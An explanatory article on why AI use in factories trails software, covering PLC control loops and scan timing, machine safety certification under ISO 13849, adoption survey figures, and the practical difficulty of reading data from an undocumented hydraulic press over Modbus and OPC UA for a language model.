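# AI in factories: old machinery, safety certification and why automation lags software

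## How a factory is controlled and kept safe

Industrial automation is the use of sensors, computers and powered machinery to make goods without a person directing each movement. Factories have relied on it increasingly since the end of the 1960s, when the programmable logic controller, or PLC, came onto the market. A PLC is a rugged computer that reads a machine's sensors and switches its motors and valves in a fixed, repeating cycle. Artificial intelligence came later. Engineers have for years used programs that learn from sensor data, for instance to predict breakdowns, but large language models, which generate text or code in reply to a prompt, have spread much faster through software work than through factories. Understanding why requires knowing which computer controls what in a plant, how fast it has to respond, how old it is, and what engineers must demonstrate before anyone works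 near the machine.

A hydraulic press illustrates most of how a factory is controlled and kept safe. A pump forces oil into a cylinder, the oil pushes down a heavy steel block called the ram, and the ram forms a metal sheet against a die. The operator lays the sheet in by hand, closes a guard door, starts the stroke, then opens the door and takes the part out.

### From the valve to the production plan

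Engineers call the computers and networks that run physical equipment operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from office IT. NIST, the US standards institute, published a guide to OT security in 2023 that starts from the control loop. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target and works out a command, and an actuator carries it out. On the press, the sensors measure oil pressure and ram position, the PLC is the controller, and the actuators are the valves that let oil into the cylinder. Each cycle of a control loop takes from milliseconds to minutes, and the press needs cycles at the fast end of that range.

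The operator screen sits above the PLC. A worker uses it to set the pressing force and read alarms, at the speed a person can read and respond. The next level is the supervisory system, which gathers data from many machines so that staff can monitor them from one place. In NIST's example of a control centre with scattered sites, the central computer collects data from each site every 5 or 60 seconds. Above that, a production management system tracks orders, recipes and quality checks, and a planning system sets how many parts the press should make next month.

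These layers follow an industry standard called ISA-95. In the OPC Foundation's *ISA-95*, a summary by an industry body for data exchange, the PLC layer responds in under a second, production management works in seconds to days, and planning in days to months. "Real time" means a few seconds after the event for production management, but a few hours after the end of the shift for planning. The standard also numbers the layers, but the numbers are a poor guide because the OPC Foundation puts supervisory systems at level 3, while Control Global, a trade magazine, puts them at level 2.

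Computers in the higher layers have more time to respond, and the kind of AI used varies accordingly. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight US and foreign partner agencies, reports that predictive machine learning is typically used in the layers up to site supervision and language models in the business layers, potentially on data exported from the plant.

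### One scan of the PLC

A PLC runs its program in a loop, and each pass is called a scan. According to Rockwell Automation's *Execution Rules*, the controller reads the inputs, runs the program, handles network messages, updates the outputs, saves the values it must keep, and sleeps until the next scan is due.

At the start of a scan on the press, the PLC might copy the state of every input into memory: guard closed, start buttons pressed, ram at the top, oil pressure normal. The program works from this copy, so every line uses the same values even if a switch changes partway through. One line amounts to "if the guard is closed, the operator is pressing both buttons and the ram is not yet at the bottom, switch on the down valve". The PLC holds the result in memory until the program has finished, then writes all the outputs together, and current flows to the valve. The PLC repeats the scan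 a few milliseconds later.

A PLC responds fastest to a signal that arrives just before it reads its inputs, because one that arrives just after has to wait for the next reading. For a program that takes 10 milliseconds, Siemens' *Interpretation of the measured variable "PN reaction time" via process image* gives a minimum reaction time of 12 milliseconds, a typical one of 20 and a maximum of 26. Scans typically take between 1 and 200 milliseconds, according to Instrumentation Tools' *PLC Processor Scan*, an engineers' forum answer. With a very large program, the scan can exceed a second, and the PLC may then miss a short signal.

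For the designer of the press, a predictable delay matters more than a short one. If the ram comes down at 200 millimetres a second, it travels about 5 millimetres in 26 milliseconds, and an engineer can allow for that by switching to slow approach 5 millimetres early. The engineer can't do the same for a controller that takes 20 milliseconds on almost every stroke but two seconds on one of them, because the ram would travel 400 millimetres in two seconds. PLCs therefore check their own timing. When a Rockwell controller overruns its set cycle time, it raises a flag, and the application no longer counts as real-time. Some other controllers stop the machine.

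A language model does not fit into this loop. It produces its reply piece by piece, so the time it takes depends on the length of the reply and how busy the computer is. Most models also run in distant data centres, which adds network delays. AWS's *Mapping to the ISA-95 Model* advises against making sensor-level control depend on remote resources, even though Amazon's cloud business would gain from selling remote computing to factories. CISA notes that engineers usually build randomness into language models, so the same input does not always give the same output. A plant could remove some of this delay and variation by running a small model on site, capping the length of its replies and switching the randomness off, but the model would still be slow next to a 10-millisecond scan.

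The timing objection doesn't rule out all uses of AI. A small neural network that performs the same number of calculations on each run takes nearly the same time, and CISA notes that some modern PLCs already run lightweight models, for example to spot abnormal readings. Timing also doesn't stop a language model from helping to write the press's program beforehand or reviewing its fault log afterwards.

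### Why old machines stay, and what goes missing

NIST estimates that office computers last three to five years and OT components 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer. The press itself can last for decades because a workshop can re-machine the cylinder and replace the seals while keeping the steel frame. The owner of a working press has good reason to keep its old controls, since new ones would not necessarily make it stamp more parts and installing them would certainly interrupt production. NIST points out that owners must often plan an outage days or weeks ahead, that both the vendor and the user need to test a software change thoroughly, and that the system may need validating again.

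Meanwhile, knowledge about the machine is lost. The PLC holds the executable program, but on many older models the names and comments that explain it exist only in the engineer's own file, which may have been on a contractor's laptop. Without that file, a technician who reads a line combining input 1.4 with memory bit 20.3 has to work out what each one means. The drawings also become outdated. An electrician might move a wire one night to get round a broken terminal, and nobody corrects the I/O list, the table that shows which sensor or valve connects to which controller address. Other knowledge is lost when people retire, such as the fact that a press needs a few warm-up strokes in winter.

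Support for operational technology (OT) often comes from a single vendor, which may go out of business or stop supporting old equipment. NIST notes that many OT systems run on operating systems for which the vendor no longer issues security fixes. Adding new software can also be difficult, because the old controller may not have enough memory, and an owner who installs another company's software without the vendor's approval can lose any remaining support.

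### Keeping hands out of the press

A mistake in controlling a machine can injure people as well as spoil a part. Most machine builders use the standard ISO 13849 for the safety-related parts of controls. *IFA Report 2/2017e*, the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) handbook on applying the standard, describes the procedure. Engineers begin with a risk assessment in which they assume the machine has no protection. They list the hazards in normal production and during setting, cleaning, maintenance and fault clearing, when people reach into places they otherwise avoid. They then try to remove each hazard by changing the design, for example by making an opening too narrow for a hand. If that fails, they add a safeguard, and they use warnings and training to address the remaining risk.

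If the safeguard depends on the control system, the engineers define a safety function, which is a function whose failure would raise the risk to people. On the press, opening the guard door must stop the ram and keep it from starting again. How reliable this function has to be depends on whether the injury would be irreversible, whether the operator is exposed often (more than once every fifteen minutes, by DGUV's rule of thumb), and whether the operator could still get out of the way. A crushed hand is irreversible, the operator reaches in on every stroke, and a fast ram leaves no time to pull back, so the function needs performance level (PL) e, the highest of the standard's five grades. If the ram moved slowly enough to dodge, PL d would be enough.

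A safe state is the condition to which a safety function brings a machine. For the press, this means that the ram stops and stays still. Cutting the power may not be enough, since a raised ram can sink under its own weight. The hydraulic circuits in DGUV's handbook deal with this through valves that springs close when the current stops, so a cut cable or failed controller also stops the ram. This causes some needless stops, which do not affect the performance level because it measures safety, not availability. For some processes, shutting everything down is not safe. A chemical reactor, for example, may need its cooling to keep running after everything else has stopped.

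Engineers usually keep safety functions separate from ordinary control. A press's ordinary program changes whenever the factory makes a new part, and if the guard function were in the same code, every change could break it. The electrohydraulic press in DGUV's handbook has an ordinary PLC and a separate safety module. Two switches of opposite type monitor the guard, so one opens its contact as the other closes. If the PLC signals the ram to move down while the guard is open, the signal has no effect because the safety module has cut the current to the valves. In another of DGUV's circuits, the ordinary PLC also helps with safety. It reads second contacts on the door switches and can shut off the motor on its own when it detects a fault.

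Process plants have followed the same principle. Their safety systems traditionally had no connection to the rest of the control system, according to NIST. Some newer products combine the two, but the safety part must still meet the safety standard.

### Random and systematic faults

Random hardware faults include a valve sticking in the press or an electrical contact welding itself shut. Nobody can tell when a particular valve will stick, but the maker can estimate how often valves of that type do, and the engineer can add a second valve and a sensor that detects when the first has failed. Systematic faults are in the design from the start. For example, the valve was too small, the program had an error, or the specification omitted the door at the back. Every press of that model has the fault, and it appears whenever the conditions for it recur.

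Engineers calculate the probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) from random faults. A dangerous failure is one that would keep the safety function from acting, rather than one that stops the press for no reason. ISO 13849 sorts the result into performance levels, and IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, sorts it into safety integrity levels (SIL). Functional safety is the discipline of showing that safety functions work when needed, despite faults. The table below shows how the bands correspond in DGUV's handbook, and its last column converts the worst value in each band into years of continuous running.

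| PL | SIL | PFH | Worst value: one dangerous failure in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 year |
| b | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

SIL 4 exists, but machinery does not use it.

The dangerous failure rate of a whole safety function is the sum of the rates of its parts. DGUV's worked examples give 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for a pair of door switches, the same for a safety module, and 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ for two monitored hydraulic valves. A guard function for the press built from these parts would come to about 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one dangerous failure in some 5,500 years, which is well inside PL e. But the figure for the switches assumes that someone opens the door once an hour. On a press that an operator loads every minute, the weaker switch would pass its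 rated 100,000 operations in under four months, so the engineer would have to choose a more durable one. Two channels are also little use if a single cause, such as an overheated control cabinet, disables both. The standard therefore awards points for precautions against common causes, and a design with two channels must score at least 65 out of 100.

These calculations would not reveal the forgotten back door, because PFH covers only random hardware failures. To deal with design errors, the standards require written specifications, rules for structuring the software, reviews, and a final validation of each safety function against what it was supposed to do. These requirements become stricter as the level rises. A PL or SIL therefore depends on both the calculated PFH and how the system was developed.

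Nearly two thirds of the failures in 34 control-system incidents analysed by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) were in place before the equipment entered service. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the primary cause was inadequate specification in 44% of the incidents, design and implementation in 15%, and installation and commissioning (testing and adjusting a machine on site before production) in 6%. Changes after commissioning caused another 20%, and operation and maintenance caused 15%. The sample is small and the analysis dates from 1995, but HSE kept it unchanged in *Out of control* (2003) and holds that the findings still apply.

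A trained model's mistakes look more like systematic faults than random ones. If a camera's neural network fails to recognise a hand in a grey glove, every copy of that network will fail on the same image, even though nothing has worn out.

### Three roles for AI

The risk of using an AI system on the press depends greatly on its role. In the first role, it advises people. A model might analyze months of pressure readings and suggest that a seal is leaking, and a technician then decides whether to look. If the model is wrong, the plant loses some time or misses a leak that it might have missed anyway. The risk is lower because a person decides whether to act on the advice, but CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and that staff who rely on the advice may lose the skill to work without it.

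In the second role, AI changes how the machine runs, for example by adjusting the pressing force from stroke to stroke or altering the PLC program. A bad choice can ruin parts or crack a die before anyone notices. CISA recommends limiting such active control unless a human is in the loop, and keeping a way to fall back to conventional automation or manual operation. The separate safety module should still protect the operator, but only while the assumptions behind it hold. If the AI speeds up the ram, the ram travels further before it stops, and a guard function that was adequate may no longer be. Engineers then have to revisit the risk assessment, and in Europe whoever made the change can also take on legal duties.

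The third role is to perform a safety function, such as detecting a hand on camera and stopping the ram. The performance level requirements above then apply to the AI, along with rules specific to AI in safety functions. CISA says that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. It is less categorical about small predictive models, and lists maintaining a known safe state among the tasks that some PLCs give them.

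The same camera and neural network above a press could have different roles: counting finished parts for the shift report, rejecting a crooked sheet before the stroke, or stopping the ram when a hand is in the way. A missed detection can injure someone only in the last role, and engineers have to show in advance how rarely the network will miss only when it is used that way.

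## How far AI use in factories trails AI use in software

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses, taken in rotation from a sample of 1.2 million, and asks whether they used AI in the last two weeks. For the period that ended on 1 November 2026, 25.0% said yes, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied. Among computing and publishing firms the share is above 60%, Lichtenberg reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Publishing is relevant to software because the US industry classification groups software publishers with newspapers.

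Roughly 12% of manufacturing businesses reported using AI in a survey that asked an expanded set of AI questions between November 2025 and February 2026, compared with nearly 40% in both information and professional services, according to Garcia Luna of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (2026). Those two sectors only loosely match software. Information also includes film studios, broadcasters and telephone companies, and professional services includes lawyers and accountants as well as contract programmers, so the share among software firms alone was probably higher than 40%.

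Since that winter, the share of all businesses using AI has grown by a factor of about 1.4. If manufacturers kept pace, about 17% of them now use it. That is only an extrapolation, but it fits manufacturers' own plans. *AI Adoption in US Manufacturing Has Quadrupled Since 2023*, an analysis of Census data by the software vendor Digit, reports that in early 2026, 17.4% of manufacturers planned to use AI. Either way, the leading sectors use AI at a little over three times the rate of manufacturing. Israel has a similar gap. The Israel Democracy Institute reports that in the country's official business survey, AI use in knowledge-intensive industries, led by high-tech, is nearly three times that in manufacturing, trade and construction.

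### What counts as use

Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about "any of its business functions". The change alone lifted the national rate of AI use from about 10% in September 2025 to 17.3% in November, according to Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank. Trend lines that span the change are therefore misleading. Digit, for example, reports that manufacturers' use rose from 1.8% in September 2023 to 13.9% in February 2026, but an unknown part of that rise comes from the new question.

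The Census Bureau changed its survey's wording again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The programmer Simon Willison, who compared the questionnaires in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026), noticed that the examples now include computer vision for quality control. Manufacturers who had never thought of an inspection camera as AI might now answer yes. The national rate of AI use hardly moved, from 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording to 24.2% and then 25.0%, but the rate among manufacturers could have changed more.

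Under the broad question, a metal shop that asks a chatbot to draft its advertisements counts the same as one that inspects every weld with a neural network. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper on the longer questionnaire, reports that 52% of the businesses that use AI apply it to sales and marketing, 45% to strategy and business development and 41% to IT. These figures cover all sectors, but if manufacturers resemble the rest, the share using AI on the factory floor is well under 12%. The count also gives a workshop with five employees the same weight as a carmaker. When the Census Bureau's researchers weighted businesses by employment, the national rate rose from 18% to 32%.

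*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a mandatory Census survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants and found that 22.8% reported some use of AI as of 2021. That is nearly twice the 12% of manufacturing businesses that reported using it about four years later. The gap is probably due to differences between the surveys rather than a fall in use. The earlier survey covered plants instead of companies, counted any use instead of use in the last two weeks, and had questions written for factories instead of for every kind of business. Use weighted by intensity was far lower than 22.8%, so many of those plants were probably barely using AI.

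Surveys of workers and executives give even higher numbers. In a survey of US workers, 35% of those in manufacturing said they used generative AI for their job in the third quarter of 2024 and 25% said so in the fourth, according to the FRED series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* from the St. Louis Federal Reserve. The ten-point drop is more likely noise from a small sample than a real decline, and the series covers manufacturers' accountants as well as their machinists. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of executives in four countries. None of these figures is definitive. The comparison between sectors is more reliable because the Census Bureau asks software publishers and foundries the same question in the same weeks, though its sector figures have standard errors of one to three percentage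 points.

### What the research literature contains

Business surveys show how many users AI has, but not what the AI does. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, a literature review by Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026), gives the best overview of that. A foundation model is a model trained on very broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks, and large language models are the main kind. In this review, an agent is a system that uses such a model to interpret a situation, decide and act, so a chatbot that only writes text doesn't qualify.

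On 8 September 2025 the team searched four bibliographic databases for publications since 2020 that combined terms for foundation models, agents and industry. Removing duplicates left 2,341 records. A language model scored each title and abstract for relevance. The researchers set the cut-off by comparing the model's scores with their own judgements, and they checked some of the rejected records by hand. They then read the remaining papers in full and kept 88 that described a concrete application.

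Each system in the 88 papers was graded by technology readiness level (TRL), a scale from 1 (basic idea) to 9 (proven in operation). Fourteen papers (15.9%) were at TRL 1 to 3, 66 (75.0%) were at TRL 4 to 6, which runs from laboratory validation to demonstration, and eight (9.1%) were at TRL 7 to 9. TRL 7 requires only a prototype in an operational setting, so fewer than eight systems may have been in routine use. Only 19 of the papers concerned production and manufacturing control. Another 34 dealt with areas such as power grids, cloud computing and transport, 28 with engineering and design, and seven with logistics.

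The researchers also collected 308 mentions of limitations from the papers. The table gives the most frequent ones.

| Limitation | Mentions | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Limited generalisation | 44 | Tested only in simulation, in a laboratory or at one site |
| Hallucination and instability | 33 | False statements, or different outputs on repeated runs |
| Poor or scarce data | 33 | Synthetic data, or machine parameters that are hard to obtain |
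| Computing cost and latency | 29 | Replies too slow or too expensive |
| Sensitivity to prompts | 22 | A change of phrasing changes the behaviour |
| Integration | 20 | Format conversions and dependence on vendors |
| Tool use | 17 | Invalid code or plans that the system cannot carry out |
| Privacy and security | 16 | Data leaks, or manipulation through the input |

Counting mentions is a weak way to measure a problem's importance, as the authors acknowledge, because a problem that stops a deployment may appear in few papers. Nearly all the papers date from 2024 or 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so hallucination and invalid code are probably smaller problems now than the table suggests. But a better model doesn't by itself supply a machine's missing parameters or a test at a second site.

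The share of deployed systems may also be low because a company that gets an agent working on its production line has little reason to write a paper about it. It may also have reasons not to, such as trade secrets or a confidentiality agreement with a supplier. Henkel and colleagues therefore describe their result as the maturity visible in the scientific literature. Their method can't distinguish a technology that few factories use from one that many use without publishing. They graded 88 papers, but nobody has graded papers on software-writing agents in the same way, so the 9.1% shows that the published industrial work is immature but not that it trails software. Only the business surveys support that comparison, since companies can report their AI use in a survey without publishing anything.

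### A loss before a gain

A factory that adopts AI may get worse results at first. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) linked AI use to the performance of US manufacturing plants, using Census data for 2017 and 2021. The two surveys covered tens of thousands of plants, according to the MIT Sloan School of Management. The data were collected before language models became common, so the study concerns older AI-related technologies with industrial uses.

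Plants that adopted AI lost productivity and profit in the short run and gained only later, a pattern economists call a productivity J-curve. Research into the causes found that adopters held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut jobs. If the press from the previous section starts stamping faster but the welding station behind it doesn't, for example, unwelded parts pile up between them, and the owner has paid for metal and labour without having anything more to sell.

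The dip in productivity may be smaller than it looks, because when a company spends months retraining staff and reorganising work, its accounts record the cost but not the know-how it gains. But in a December 2025 draft, still marked preliminary, the authors argue that mismeasurement doesn't explain the whole dip, because the extra inventory and other changes in the plants are direct signs of a costly adjustment.

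Older businesses lost the most. About a third of the loss at older plants came from abandoning structured production management practices, such as tracking defects and reviewing output against targets. The study does not establish why they dropped these routines. Managers may have thought the new system made them unnecessary, or perhaps nobody had time for them during the change. Growth strategies reduced the losses, as did spillovers within a firm, where one part of a company benefits from what another is doing. McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI "isn't plug-and-play" and that the friction is worst for established firms.

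The later gain is less certain than the early loss. Plants that had adopted AI before 2017 grew faster over time, but only if they survived, and comparing survivors leaves out the plants where the investment went badly. An owner deciding today can't know which group the plant will join. Waiting can be sensible for an owner with a working machine and a full order book, and if many owners waited, it would look like a lag in the statistics.

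### Whether factories are behind at all

Some of the gap may come from measuring AI use instead of automation in general. Factories automated their work long before offices did. A factory installed the first industrial robot, Unimate, in 1961, and factories began using programmable logic controllers (PLCs) at the end of the decade. A factory that uses little AI can therefore still be highly automated.

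The literature review contains some support for this. Researchers built software agents for production control for decades before language models, mostly with fixed rules or optimisation methods. In an earlier review of such systems, planning made up 35.6% of the recorded purposes. Among the newer agents it makes up 6.5%, while helping users, which was absent from the earlier review, makes up 30.9%. Henkel and colleagues suspect that language models are rarely used for planning because their output is unreliable, and consider conventional algorithms superior for well-defined tasks such as scheduling. A plant whose scheduling program already works gains little by replacing it with a language model.

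AI's spread in factories also looks less slow when compared with earlier technologies. Goldschlag notes that electric motors took 45 years from their first use in a factory to reach 78% of capacity, and that 12% of US manufacturing plants used robots in 2021, six decades after Unimate, the first industrial robot. AI has reached a similar share of manufacturing businesses much sooner, although subscribing to an office chatbot is far easier than installing a robot.

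But the robot figure also weakens the claim that factories have already automated everything worth automating. Even in transportation equipment, where robots are most common, 31% of plants had them in 2021. McElheran and colleagues found that AI use went together with cloud computing and predictive analytics, but not with older computers on site, and that adopters went on to buy more robots. If AI were mainly redundant in well-automated plants, we would expect roughly the reverse. How productive a plant had been beforehand did not predict whether it used AI.

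Plants that gave reasons for not using AI most often named its cost and the lack of an applicable use, followed by a lack of expertise. The lack of an applicable use is hard to interpret. The owner of a forty-year-old press may have checked and found nothing that AI could improve, or may have been unable to check because the machine produces no data that a model could use.

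## Connecting AI to an old machine without documentation

An old machine that seems to produce no data may hold plenty of data that nobody can interpret. Suppose the owner of the hydraulic press described earlier wants a language model to answer questions about it, such as why it stopped twice last night. The press runs well, but its builder has closed, the file with the program's names and comments is missing, and the I/O list is wrong in several places. The owner decides that the new system may read from the press but never write to it, so the model only advises people, and the control program and guard function stay as they are. Writing new control code for such a machine is a separate task, and European law has a test for when a retrofit creates new duties.

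### Getting values out of the press

An electrician switches the press off, opens the control cabinet and photographs the PLC's model number, the plug-in modules, the communication sockets and the numbers on the wires. The model number is the most useful, because the PLC's maker may still publish manuals long after the press builder has gone out of business. Those manuals explain how a module turns a voltage into a number, but not which sensor is wired to which terminal on this press.

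The owner then chooses how to collect the values. One option is a gateway, a small computer that requests values from the PLC through a communication socket and passes them on in a modern format. It can read almost everything in the PLC's memory, including counters and alarms that exist nowhere else. But the PLC handles network messages during its scan, so frequent requests lengthen the scan, and the owner should request only a few values at a modest rate.

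The electrician could instead fit a signal isolator, which copies a sensor's voltage or current to a second output without disturbing the original signal. This works with any PLC, however old, but only for signals that travel along a wire. The stroke counter is a number in the PLC's memory, so an isolator can't pick it up.

New sensors can collect data without connecting to the old controls. A clamp around the motor cable measures the pump's current, and its data sheet gives the range and unit. Gagne (2026), in *Bridging The Gap From Legacy Hardware To Industrial AI*, recommends fitting old motor controls with smart variable-frequency drives, which set a motor's speed electronically, instead of replacing whole production lines. These drives don't suit a read-only project because they change how the pump runs.

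The least intrusive option is to point a camera at the machine's dials and screen. *Computer Vision Toolkit for Non-invasive Monitoring of Factory Floor Artifacts* (2020) describes software that turned the gauges and readouts of old machines into standard machine data without connecting to them. If the camera was knocked, however, someone had to set up the whole toolkit again by hand.

Models that take both images and text could remove much of that set-up, and they have improved quickly. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (October 2025) tested 18 of them on 1,272 photographs of real instruments. The best model read 30.2% of the instruments correctly overall and 80.2% of the digital displays. It got the unit right 96.2% of the time, so its wrong readings usually had the correct unit. Six months later, Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, reported that Google DeepMind's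 new robotics model scored 93% on the company's own instrument test, against 23% for the previous version. The new model zooms in on the dial and runs code to work out where the needle lies between two marks; without those steps it scored 86%. Boston Dynamics, whose Spot robot photographs instruments on its rounds of industrial sites, helped identify instrument reading as a use for the model.

Moving needles are harder to read. In *Lost in Motion*, Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues (2026) filmed three instruments while a testing machine moved them at set speeds, and gave the 54 videos to four models from OpenAI and Google. To pass, a model had to keep its average error within 5% of the scale and follow the true curve closely. Only GPT-5.4 Thinking passed, and only in two settings on one linear gauge. The other outputs often stayed flat and then jumped, which the researchers attribute to models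 looking at a few stills instead of continuous motion. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may do better. On the press, a camera suits the air-supply gauge, which hardly moves, better than the hydraulic gauge, which swings with every stroke.

### What Modbus, OPC UA and MCP carry

The owner needs the gateway to read the stroke counter and the alarms. The PLC offers Modbus, a protocol from 1979 that many controllers and instruments still support. Modbus arranges data in four tables. Real Time Automation, a maker of industrial gateways, lists them as on/off inputs, on/off outputs, input registers and output registers. Each register holds 16 bits. When the gateway requests registers 100 and 101, it receives two whole numbers between 0 and 65,535. The reply contains no name, unit or scale, and nothing in it shows whether the registers hold two separate values or two halves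 of one.

OPC UA, standardised as IEC 62541, is a newer and richer protocol. *A Kafka-Centric Communication Fabric for Near-Real-Time, Cloud-Replicated Closed-Loop Manufacturing Process Control* (2026) describes it as vendor-neutral, with encrypted sessions and data models that a client can browse, though a single server slows down as more clients connect. An OPC UA server presents a machine as a tree of named values with data types, and can include their units and ranges. It can also offer methods, which are functions that other programs call to operate the machine. Somebody still has to fill in the names and units. If the gateway republishes the press's Modbus registers through OPC UA and nobody adds this information, the entries will have uninformative names such as "Register_100".

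The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that connects language models to other software. An MCP server publishes a list of tools and the inputs each one takes. The model picks a tool, such as "read registers", and the server runs it and returns the result. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) describes how such tools can call OPC UA methods, which would let a model start a machine as well as read from it.

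*IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents MCP servers for Modbus, OPC UA and MQTT, a protocol in which devices send values to a central broker. The servers were tested in 870 runs, all on simulated devices and with fixed sequences of calls rather than calls chosen by a model. All 480 ordinary runs succeeded. In all 210 runs with deliberate faults, the server returned a structured error, for example when a program tried to write a number too large for a 16-bit register. A setting blocks writing altogether, which is what the press's owner wants. The servers check a number's format and whether an address exists, but a wrong interpretation passes both checks. Xavier and colleagues note that projects in real plants often begin with incomplete register maps.

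### Two numbers from the press

Register 100 contains 13,824. The owner suspects that it is the pressure of the compressed air that blows finished parts out of the die. In Siemens' *S7-400 Automation System Module Data* (2016), 27,648 stands for 100% of a module's measuring range, so on such a module 13,824 is half the range. If the module is set to 0 to 10 volts and the sensor puts out 0 to 10 volts for 0 to 10 bar, the pressure is

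13,824 ÷ 27,648 × 10 bar = 5 bar.

Both conditions are facts about this particular press, and the number contains neither. The table shows how the answer changes with them.

| Module setting | Sensor | Pressure at 13,824 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 V | 0 to 10 V for 0 to 10 bar | 5 bar |
| 0 to 10 V | 0 to 10 V for 0 to 16 bar | 8 bar |
| 0 to 10 V | 0 to 5 V for 0 to 10 bar | 10 bar |
| 1 to 5 V | 1 to 5 V for 0 to 10 bar | 5 bar |
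| 0 to 10 V | 0 to 10 V for 0 to 10 bar, measured from vacuum | about 4 bar above the surrounding air |

Other makers' modules have the same ambiguity. In a table from ABB, the value 32,511 corresponds to 2.94, 5.88 or 11.76 volts, or to about 23 milliamps, depending on the range setting. Some values are fault codes. On the 1 to 5 volt setting, a Siemens module returns 32,767 both when the voltage is too high and when it is so low that the wire must be broken. A program that applied the formula without checking for fault codes would report a cut wire as a pressure of 11.9 bar.

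The second number comes from a force meter bolted to the press years ago. It measures 123.0 tonnes and sends this over Modbus as a 32-bit floating-point number, which needs two registers. The standard encoding of 123.0 in hexadecimal is 42F6 0000. The first register holds the sign, the size and the leading digits, and the second holds the remaining digits, which here are all zero. If the gateway combines the registers in the wrong order, it gets 0000 42F6, which is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴¹, and the screen shows 0.0.

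Modbus only moves 16-bit words, as the chip maker Espressif explains in its programming guide, and vendors who combine several words may send either the most or the least significant word first. Real Time Automation's introduction shows the more significant half going first. The instrument maker Vaisala sends the less significant half first, citing a Modbus specification, and warns that some receiving software expects the opposite. On the sc100, a water-analysis controller from Hach, the swapped order is the default but a menu can change it, so even the right manual wouldn't show which order a given unit uses. According to *Modbus details*, in the documentation of the programming library MinimalModbus, users have to choose the byte order because manufacturers differ.

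The wrong word order often produces an absurd number, as Chipkin's *How Real (Floating Point) and 32-bit Data is Encoded in Modbus RTU* shows with 123,456. A force of 123.4 tonnes would read as roughly minus 108 million, which any range check would catch. But every whole number from 1 to 255 has zeros in its second word and becomes almost zero when the words are swapped. A meter that reports whole tonnes in that range would therefore always show 0.0, which is also the correct reading for an idle press.

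An AI tool has no obvious reason to reject either mistake, because eight bar and zero tonnes are both within the normal ranges and consistent with the manuals. A capable model with access to more signals might still notice that the parts counter keeps rising while the force stays at zero. The pressure error is much harder to detect. If the true range is 10 bar and the software assumes 16, every reading is too high by the same factor, so trends and correlations look the same. The owner needs evidence from outside the data, such as the sensor's nameplate or a second gauge.

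### How much language models can recover

When a machine has a manual, language models can already do much of the reading. *RAG-Based Auto-Configuration for Industrial Fieldbus Devices* (Ganie, Ezzini and Marazi, 2026) describes a system that searches device manuals for the relevant passages, has a small open model write the device's configuration, checks the result against fixed rules, and reads back every value after writing it. In 12 runs on four documented devices, nine configurations were exactly right. The three failures were all on the OPC UA device, where the model left out the list of values even though the passages in its prompt contained it. The system's field-level score, which penalizes both wrong and missing entries, was 0.87 out of 1. In a separate test, it used the original 254-page manual and register list of a real robot model to configure a simulated copy, and did so correctly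 in all three runs.

The fifth device had no manual. The system refused to configure it in all three attempts, after about half a second, because no passage matched the request well enough. Across the test questions, the match score was at least 0.53 for documented devices and at most 0.06 for undocumented ones. Refusing is the safe response, but the owner of the press is no closer to connecting it. A larger model would probably fix the OPC UA failures, but it would still have no documentation for terminal 7.

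*FacProcessTwin* (Pulse, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested matching signals to steps in a process, using documents from an Australian food manufacturer. The system built models of 16 production processes from the plant's written procedures, then attached tags, the live values on OPC UA servers, to the right steps. For 20 tags, there were two candidates for the same step. A version that never asked anyone attached all 20 and got 15 wrong, including the temperature of the tube that holds the product hot during sterilisation, a critical point for food safety. The full version stopped and asked the operator each time, so it made no silent errors on these tags.

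Both versions were right only about 90% of the time on the tags that seemed clear. The full system also created 32 unneeded links to a second cooker, because the documents didn't specify which cooker each product used. Pulse and colleagues conclude that richer data sources would help more here than a larger model. Even with the questions, each process model took 5.2 minutes on average, against 31.8 minutes for one person working by hand. But their approach depends on an operator who knows the answers, and the person who knew the old press may have retired.

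Models handle a machine's signals well once somebody has written down what they are. Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, let models change four values on a Siemens PLC in response to 50 typed commands. They gave every model a handmade dictionary with each variable's name, address and data type. OpenAI's GPT-5 models carried out 96 to 98% of the commands correctly, and two models running on local computers carried out 90%. Most of the errors were lost minus signs. In one case, GPT-5 raised the motor speed by 10 when told to reduce it by 10. Errors like this are a good reason to keep the press's connection read-only. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) describes an agent that helps to program PLCs, and there too the engineer supplies the I/O list, the labels and the module layout before the agent starts.

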